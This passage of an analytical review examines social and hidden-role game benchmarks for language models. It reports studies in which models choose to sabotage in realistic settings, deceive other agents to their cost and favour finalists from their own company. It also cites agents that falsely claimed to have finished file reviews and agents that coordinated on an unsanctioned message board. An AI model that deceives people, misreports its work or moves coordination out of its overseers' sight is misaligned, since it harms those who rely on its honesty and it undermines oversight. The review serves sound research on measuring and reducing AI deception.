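The two studies can both be right, since they gave their judges different tasks. SocialGym's judge had to tell a winner from a loser, often when the two differed greatly in skill, and the transcript included the result. In Social Arena, the two replies are short, the conversation stops before anyone reacts, and the better reply may depend on a small detail. For example, Alex could offer Jamie a job, which is generous but might embarrass him. The annotators' guidelines also contain rules that a judge might not share, such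 as preferring a firm reply when a compromise would make the character look weak and cause trouble later.

Averaging also helps in SocialGym. A judge that makes many mistakes about individual players can still rank ten models correctly if the mistakes cancel out over thousands of episodes. Such a judge might be good enough for a leaderboard but not for training, where it has to score one reply at a time.

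Social Arena's main ranking of 15 models comes from 17,676 human votes on their replies, not from judges. The order again depended on the setting. The rankings for family, friendship and romance scenarios were each stable when Wang and colleagues split the data in half, but they didn't resemble each other much. The rankings for workplace and business scenarios were similar to those for conflicts, probably because so many workplace and business scenarios involve a conflict.

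Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is largely independent of problem-solving because some models that do equally well on science and coding tests rank far apart on social intelligence, but a few such pairs can't establish that. The smaller models came last, as one would expect if the two abilities were related, and in SocialGym the overall rating correlated with MMLU-Pro scores at 0.79.

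### When mistakes decide the ranking

SocialGym tests unmodified models. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents that they had trained, prompted or fitted with extra software. The agents played four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can talk before each choice. In Codenames, one teammate gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which words on a board it refers to. Secret Mafia is a six-player version of Werewolf.

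The rankings mean different things because the harness treats invalid moves differently in each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it replaces them with "cooperate", so no game ended early. In Codenames, an illegal clue ends the game at once, which happened in 38.6% of final-stage games. In Secret Mafia, 50.3% of final-stage games contained at least one error, such as a Doctor trying to protect a dead player.

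The top small-model agent in Secret Mafia made an error in only four of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129. In 61 games, an opponent's error ended the game. These games lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. The agent's rating is therefore mostly evidence that it followed the rules while others didn't, though it may also have been good at deception. The organisers say much the same, and suggest treating a ranking as a measure of surviving other agents' failures when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failure comes less than halfway through a normal game's length.

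SocialGym has less of this problem. Its harness could use 94.9% of the models' replies as written, though the share it couldn't use ranged from 0.6% for GPT-5-mini to 11.1% for Qwen3-1.7B.

The three best small-model teams in the other games did not finish in the same order each time. RLGaming's agent had the lowest rating of the three in Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma but the highest in Codenames. Its lead in Codenames was narrow, and 36 of its 69 games there ended with an opponent's illegal clue, so the result is weak evidence that it was better with words.

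The competition also showed that agents can gain a lot from preparing for particular games. A team called In2AI trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, and its agent came first across the three games even in the division without a size limit, ahead of agents that used GPT-5 with prompting alone. In Colonel Blotto, a network with 6.8 million parameters that wasn't a language model won 78.4% of its games. RLGaming reported that its trained agents relied too heavily on particular troop allocations and ended up always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A high score after such training may show little beyond skill at the game against the opponents the agent met.

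### How general a claim can be

GPT-5-mini led all five game families in SocialGym, so it has the strongest claim of the ten models to a general ability. But it was only a middling spy in Resistance, and no model was strong as the minority in Undercover, where players must blend in without being told that their secret word differs from the majority's. These results support calling GPT-5-mini the best of the ten at these games, but not the most socially intelligent, since Social Arena's conversations require tact and understanding that few of the games reward.

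For the other models, even "good at social games" is too broad. Gemma3-4B ranked third of ten at bluffing games but eighth at hidden-role games, and Game Arena's top Werewolf model came eighth at poker. The data better support claims about one family of games and, where possible, about one side in a game.

He and colleagues also tried to teach models general lessons. GPT-5-mini played hidden-role games against itself and wrote a strategy guide for its later games. A guide based on Werewolf raised its werewolves' win rate from 37% to 67%. Guides based on other games changed its average rating by −13 points, with an interval from −51 to 24, so they may not have helped. Writing a guide is only one way to transfer a skill, and the reinforcement learning on game results described earlier did partly carry over to new games.

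The records released by the MindGames organisers already make a stronger test of general ability possible. Between 41 and 55 agents played each game in the final stage. If 40 of them played both Codenames and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a correlation of 0.5 between their ratings would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.70, compared with −0.19 to 0.86 for ten models. The calculation would need to exclude games that ended in errors, because an agent that follows formats reliably will do well in every game for that reason alone. Many of the agents run on Qwen3-8B, so 40 agents would count for fewer than 40 independent cases.

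## What board games leave out

A model whose ratings agreed across every family of games could still behave differently at work, where nobody is assigned a secret role. Games do have advantages, though. Researchers can check a player's claim about its role against the game log, but often nobody can check what two companies' agents tell each other when they negotiate by email. If players trust the wrong person, they only lose a game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe Werewolf as a secure sandbox in which models have to both produce and detect manipulation. Their software also lets researchers change the discussion or voting format while keeping the other rules the same.

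Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, saved 30 Werewolf games at the start of each day and ran 4,335 replays of single days. In some, a language model rewrote one player's remarks in simpler, richer or more polite English while keeping their content. The rewriting did not change how much the other players trusted the speaker. In control replays with no rewriting, 14% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Without those controls, the researchers might have attributed these vote changes to the wording.

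### Permission to lie

The rules of Werewolf require some players to deceive, so playing a werewolf convincingly doesn't show that a model would lie unprompted. Similarly, a person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily more likely to cheat on an expense claim. Writers on games call the suspension of ordinary social rules during play the "magic circle", an idea that goes back to the historian Johan Huizinga.

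*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and addresses it with a hidden-role game. Five players go on three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a Cooperator, who helps the mission, or a Defector, who sabotages it. Only Defectors learn what everyone chose. A mission has up to five events.

1. The leader draws six cards. An event card shows which of them help the mission and which harm it.
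2. The players pass the hand around. Each secretly plays a card, or discards one, draws two more and plays one of those.
3. The harness shuffles the five played cards and reveals them. The players discuss them and vote on whether to end the mission early.

At the end of the mission, the Cooperators can accuse someone by majority vote. They score points for playing helpful cards and for catching a Defector, and lose points for accusing one another. A lone Defector that isn't caught gets a bonus if it plays at least three harmful cards or if the group stops early. Harmful cards don't prove guilt, because a Cooperator may have nothing better to play. Olson and colleagues calculate that five Cooperators playing as well as possible would still play three harmful cards in about 9% of missions.

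The same game comes in ten themes. One is a fantasy quest, and eight have realistic settings. In the hospital theme, for example, Defectors secretly favour some patients, and in the insurance theme they deny claims for profit. The criminal theme reverses the morality, since Cooperators help a criminal job succeed and Defectors side with undercover police.

Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. The table shows how often each model chose to be a Defector, as a percentage calculated from the published cooperation rates.

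| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Hospital | Insurance | Energy | Acquisition | Military | Parenting | Policing | Criminal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 16 | 33 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 23 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 14 | 43 | 12 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 61 | 16 | 3 | 14 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 31 | 22 |
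| Qwen2.5 | 88 | 17 | 21 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 25 | 13 | 29 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 | 20 | 58 | 19 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 21 | 11 | 18 | 71 | 24 |
| Qwen3 | 43 | 43 | 44 | 28 | 22 | 35 | 32 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| Gemma3-12B | 8 | 69 | 18 | 24 | 17 | 63 | 14 | 17 | 9 | 34 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 46 | 34 | 27 | 20 | 19 | 34 | 23 | 15 | 30 | 31 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 | 43 | 52 | 29 | 11 | 15 | 24 | 39 | 26 | 31 | 40 | 31 |
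| Gemma3-27B | 15 | 85 | 64 | 0 | 5 | 26 | 14 | 81 | 88 | 88 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 87 | 71 | 77 | 78 | 84 | 80 | 78 | 78 | 84 | 80 |

The magic circle seems to hold for most of these models. On average, the models defected 40% of the time in the fantasy theme and 25% in the eight realistic ones. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 88% and 13%. The two Gemma models did the opposite. Gemma3-12B defected in 8% of fantasy missions and 69% of financial ones. A model's behavior in one realistic theme also doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another, since Gemma3-27B never defected in the insurance theme but did so 88% of the time as a police officer.

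Olson and colleagues conclude that all twelve models are willing to act unethically, but the evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is thin. It defected an average of 0.5% of the time in the eight realistic themes, and nearly all its defections came from the fantasy quest and the theme where Defectors side with the police. Each model played at least 30 games per theme and chose a role three times per game, so a 1% rate in one theme can reflect a single choice.

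Becoming a Defector also isn't the same as lying. GPT-4o sorted the Defectors' successful deceptive remarks into outright falsehoods, omissions, attempts to influence the others, and blame-shifting. Falsehoods made up 9% of these remarks for DeepSeek-Qwen and at most 1% for every other model.

LieCraft only partly answers the permission objection. It lets a model choose whether to deceive instead of ordering it to, but even in the hospital theme, the prompt explains the rules and the points, so the model may see defecting as just another legal move. Defecting is also usually a good move, because the designers set the points so that a lone Defector should score three to ten more than a Cooperator on average, to make up for the risk.

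One experiment suggests that the choice reflects more than the rules. Olson and colleagues altered open-weight models to weaken their tendency to refuse requests. The Gemma and DeepSeek models then defected much more often, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. The training that makes Gemma and DeepSeek models refuse harmful requests outside games probably also restrains them in LieCraft. But the altered models also played worse, so general damage to their abilities could explain some of the change.

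### Deception without assigned roles

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) removed the deceptive role and tested newer models. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth is a "death room". Only one agent, the informed agent, knows which room that is. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents in the same food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point.

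If the informed agent warns everyone and the group spreads out as well as it can, two agents score 2 and two score 1, an average of 1.5. If the informed agent keeps quiet and another agent takes the death room, the informed agent can have a food room to itself and score 2. It therefore gains about half a point by keeping quiet, while the victim loses two or three.

Each of the eight models was the informed agent in 49 runs. Across all runs, the informed agent deceived the others 73% of the time. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues count silence as deception, which accounts for much of Grok's rate. But Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, which is deception under most definitions. The prompt may have encouraged the models to hide the information, since it told the informed agent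 that its knowledge was secret and that it should maximise its score.

Small changes to the prompts also changed the rates a great deal. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew about the death room, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived in most runs. A rate from Four Bridges therefore describes a model's behavior in one situation rather than a fixed disposition.

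Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal had much less effect. Only Claude Opus 5's rate changed substantially, falling to 76%. The models may not have cared about the victim, or they may have treated "fatal" as just part of a game in which the actual penalty was one point. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may weigh the consequences of deception less in a game than in deployment.

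Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the least willing to defect in LieCraft, while two later Claude models deceived in every standard run of Four Bridges. Both the models and the game differ, so this doesn't show that Claude models have become less honest. Running LieCraft with the newer models would show whether the difference comes from the models or the game.

### Rules the models already know

Hidden-role games are popular, and there is plenty of advice online about how to play them. *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023) reports that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 could already answer questions about Avalon. An impressive move may therefore come from a strategy guide. For example, Gemini could have worked out the alliance of Seer and Doctor that Game Arena's designers had to weaken, or it could have read about it.

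One way to test this is to disguise the game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played tic-tac-toe with the letters B and W instead of X and O, and the prompt didn't name the game. They played about as well as before, but summaries of their reasoning often named tic-tac-toe, so the disguise didn't work very well. The result shows that the models don't need the familiar name and symbols, but it doesn't show that they could play an unfamiliar game as well.

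Other games give more reason for concern. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that models played decently in positions like those they had probably seen in training, but their play was brittle elsewhere. The researchers could not entirely rule out that the unfamiliar positions were also harder. Familiarity can also mislead a model. In a tower-defence game described in *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025), models used terms from the video game *Plants vs. Zombies* even when these conflicted with the stated rules. The researchers had to reword the game to stop this.

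Werewolf has many versions, so a model could also make mistakes by following the wrong version's rules. To test this, Song and colleagues reminded six models of the rules used in the televised games. GPT-5-nano's score on the speech questions rose by 5.7%, but no other model's rose by more than 2.3%, and decision scores hardly changed. Confusion about the rules therefore explains few of these models' mistakes.

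LieCraft is new, so models are unlikely to have memorised it directly, but its secret sabotage cards resemble Avalon's fail cards, and advice about Avalon could still help. A better test would change a rule that the usual advice depends on. For instance, researchers could rename every role in Werewolf and make the Seer's checks wrong one time in five. A model that understands the change should trust the Seer less than it does under the normal rules.

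### Language and local knowledge

A model may also play well only when it knows the game's subject matter. Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multicultural Spyfall* with 9,000 games between six models. In each game, four players running on one model know a secret place or food, and a spy running on another model doesn't. All five see the same list of 30 possible answers. As they question each other, the four try to find the spy without giving the secret away, and the spy tries to work it out.

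Some games used the names of ordinary places, such as those in the original Spyfall, translated into each language. Others used places or foods from Indonesia, China or Egypt. The table shows how often the spies' guesses were correct.

| Language | Ordinary places | Local places | Local food |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.3% | – | – |
| Indonesian | 67.1% | 49.6% | 40.9% |
| Chinese | 64.2% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
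| Egyptian Arabic | 59.5% | 33.8% | 24.4% |

Translating the ordinary places lowered accuracy by at most eight points, while switching to local subjects lowered it by 10 to 35. In one case, the secret was *loloh cemcem*, a traditional Indonesian drink. Some weaker models that were supposed to know it answered as if it were fried food, and the spy guessed *martabak*, a kind of stuffed pancake. The spy had drawn a sensible conclusion from wrong answers, but a reader who saw only the result might blame its reasoning.

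Lack of knowledge may not explain the whole difference, because the local lists could also be harder. Thirty Egyptian foods may be more alike than a hospital, a beach and a bank, so even an Egyptian player might guess them less often. Games between people from each country would show how much harder the lists are, if at all.

The language of the game affected the weaker models more. When Llama 3.1 8B was on the informed side, it gave away the secret in 17% of English games and 37% of Indonesian games, while the two Gemini models never did. In games about ordinary places, the gap between the top and bottom ratings was 217 points in English and 503 in Egyptian Arabic. A Gemini model still came first and Llama last in every combination of language and subject.

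Some of that gap arises because models fail to follow the format. About 19% of games ended when a model quit, for example because the harness couldn't read its reply, and Llama was responsible for 71% of these exits. If an informed player quits, the spy wins without fooling anyone.

### Who else plays and votes

In the same games, Qwen3-30B had a higher overall rating than Gemma3-12B but won less than 47% of their head-to-head games. Qwen did better than Gemma against the two Gemini models. So which of the two looks stronger depends on how often each plays each opponent.

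Opponents matter even more when they also choose the winner. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven agents talk in private pairs, make speeches and vote one agent out each round. After five rounds, the five eliminated players choose the winner from the two finalists. An agent that betrays too many others on its way to the final may lose their votes.

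Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. His rating method gives each model a skill $\lambda$ and estimates its chance of winning against a group of players $I$ as

$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_{j\in I}\lambda_j}$$

GPT-5.5 had the highest skill, 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/11.64, or 48%, of its games. It won 68 of 152, or 45%, against the opponents it met.

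The formula assumes that a model's skill is the same whoever else is playing, but Murphy found evidence against this. In finals between models from different companies, voters from the same company as a finalist were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support it than voters from other companies were (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists. The estimates for Anthropic, Google and xAI were too uncertain to establish a preference.

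The players had anonymous names, so this probably isn't deliberate loyalty. Models from one company may argue alike and respond favorably to each other's speeches. This preference can change who wins. Suppose five voters each choose at random between two finalists. If one voter becomes 15.7 percentage points more likely to support the OpenAI finalist, that finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 56%, because the other four voters split evenly three times in eight and leave that voter to decide the result.

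This can't easily explain GPT-5.5's large lead over GPT-5.2, since both come from OpenAI. But it makes comparisons between companies less certain, because OpenAI models took the top three places and many other OpenAI models in the pool could vote for them. Murphy could recalculate the winners without votes from a finalist's own company to see whether the ranking changes.

### Fixed teams, turns and endings

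A board game also fixes many things that agents could change in other settings. In Werewolf, persuasion can't change a player's role, so the game doesn't test whether one agent can persuade another to abandon its goal. *Even More Deception* (2026) loosens this structure with a version of Werewolf in which a player's own goal may help its team, hinder it, or be unrelated to it.

Most of the games also give each player a turn, whereas Four Bridges runs in real time, so a slow model's message can arrive after the other agents have committed to their rooms. An agent that tells the truth too late may do as much harm as one that keeps quiet, even though it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

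Like a Sotopia episode, a game usually ends before a lie can have consequences. *LH-DECEPTION* simulates longer work, in which one agent carries out a series of connected tasks while another supervises it and gives feedback. A false report on an early task can therefore cause problems in later ones.

The harness of a board game also carries every message and allows only the moves in the rules. Players can't open a private channel, look something up or bring in another agent, and leaving usually counts as a loss. Agents with access to real software have more options. Casey and colleagues note that in August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents at OpenAI had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate.

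The best defence of games is that their limits make the results interpretable. If agents could change the rules, their teams and their tools all at once, researchers could not tell which freedom had changed the agents' behaviour. They could instead add one freedom at a time. For example, they could add an unofficial message board to a Werewolf game's software without mentioning it in the rules, then record which agents find it and what they use it for.

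### Do game scores predict anything outside?

No published study seems to have tested directly whether a model's score in a hidden-role game predicts how it behaves outside games. Such a study would need to measure the same models in both settings.

The closest evidence concerns whether models' answers about everyday situations predict their game results, rather than the reverse. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a questionnaire about everyday decisions, negotiation and similar situations, and used it to place each model on a scale from compliant to persuasive. The models then played Werewolf with random roles. Models nearer the persuasive end won 40–51% of their games, and those nearer the compliant end won 54–57%.

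Each model played 72 games, so its win rate has a margin of error of about 11 points. The difference between the two groups is suggestive at most, and a third factor, such as general ability, could explain it. A questionnaire also records a model's stated behavior rather than its actual behavior. The study is therefore weak evidence that something measured outside a game predicts results inside it, and it provides no evidence that Werewolf scores predict how a model behaves at work.

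In Four Bridges, Casey and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B to test two existing methods for making models more honest. Tommaso Tosato, one of the researchers, had helped develop both methods outside the game. The first pushes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, and the second trains the model to answer honestly under pressure. Without either method, the model deceived the other agents in 86% of runs. The strongest version of the first method reduced this to 0%, and the second reduced it to 6%.

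This suggests that honesty inside and outside the game partly depends on the same features of the model. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect. However, they tested only one model, and both methods drew on the same data. Even if a method works in both settings, the models that deceive most in the game may not be the ones that deceive most elsewhere.

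Training on games has not settled the question either. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* describes agents that were rewarded for reading other players correctly and influencing them. Both skills improved along with the agents' results, but the reported gains are in Werewolf and Avalon.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of simulated races to develop AI, labels moves "safe" and "unsafe" but cautions that these labels don't measure a model's general safety. The *WOLF* paper also acknowledges that results from its stylised version of Werewolf may not fully generalise. By contrast, Casey and colleagues expect the tendencies they measured to matter in real deployments, where agents also have goals and private information, but they don't test this.

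Casey and colleagues cite work by Smyth and colleagues (2026) on agents that had to review a set of files. The agents skipped some of the files in most runs, and in most of those runs they hid this or falsely claimed to have finished. A fairly simple, direct test would be to give this task to the eight models from Four Bridges and check whether the ones that deceived most in the game also made the most false claims about their work.

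Eight models would be too few, though, since even a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.94. With 30 models, the interval would narrow to 0.45 to 0.85. The researchers would also have to rule out general ability as the explanation for the correlation.
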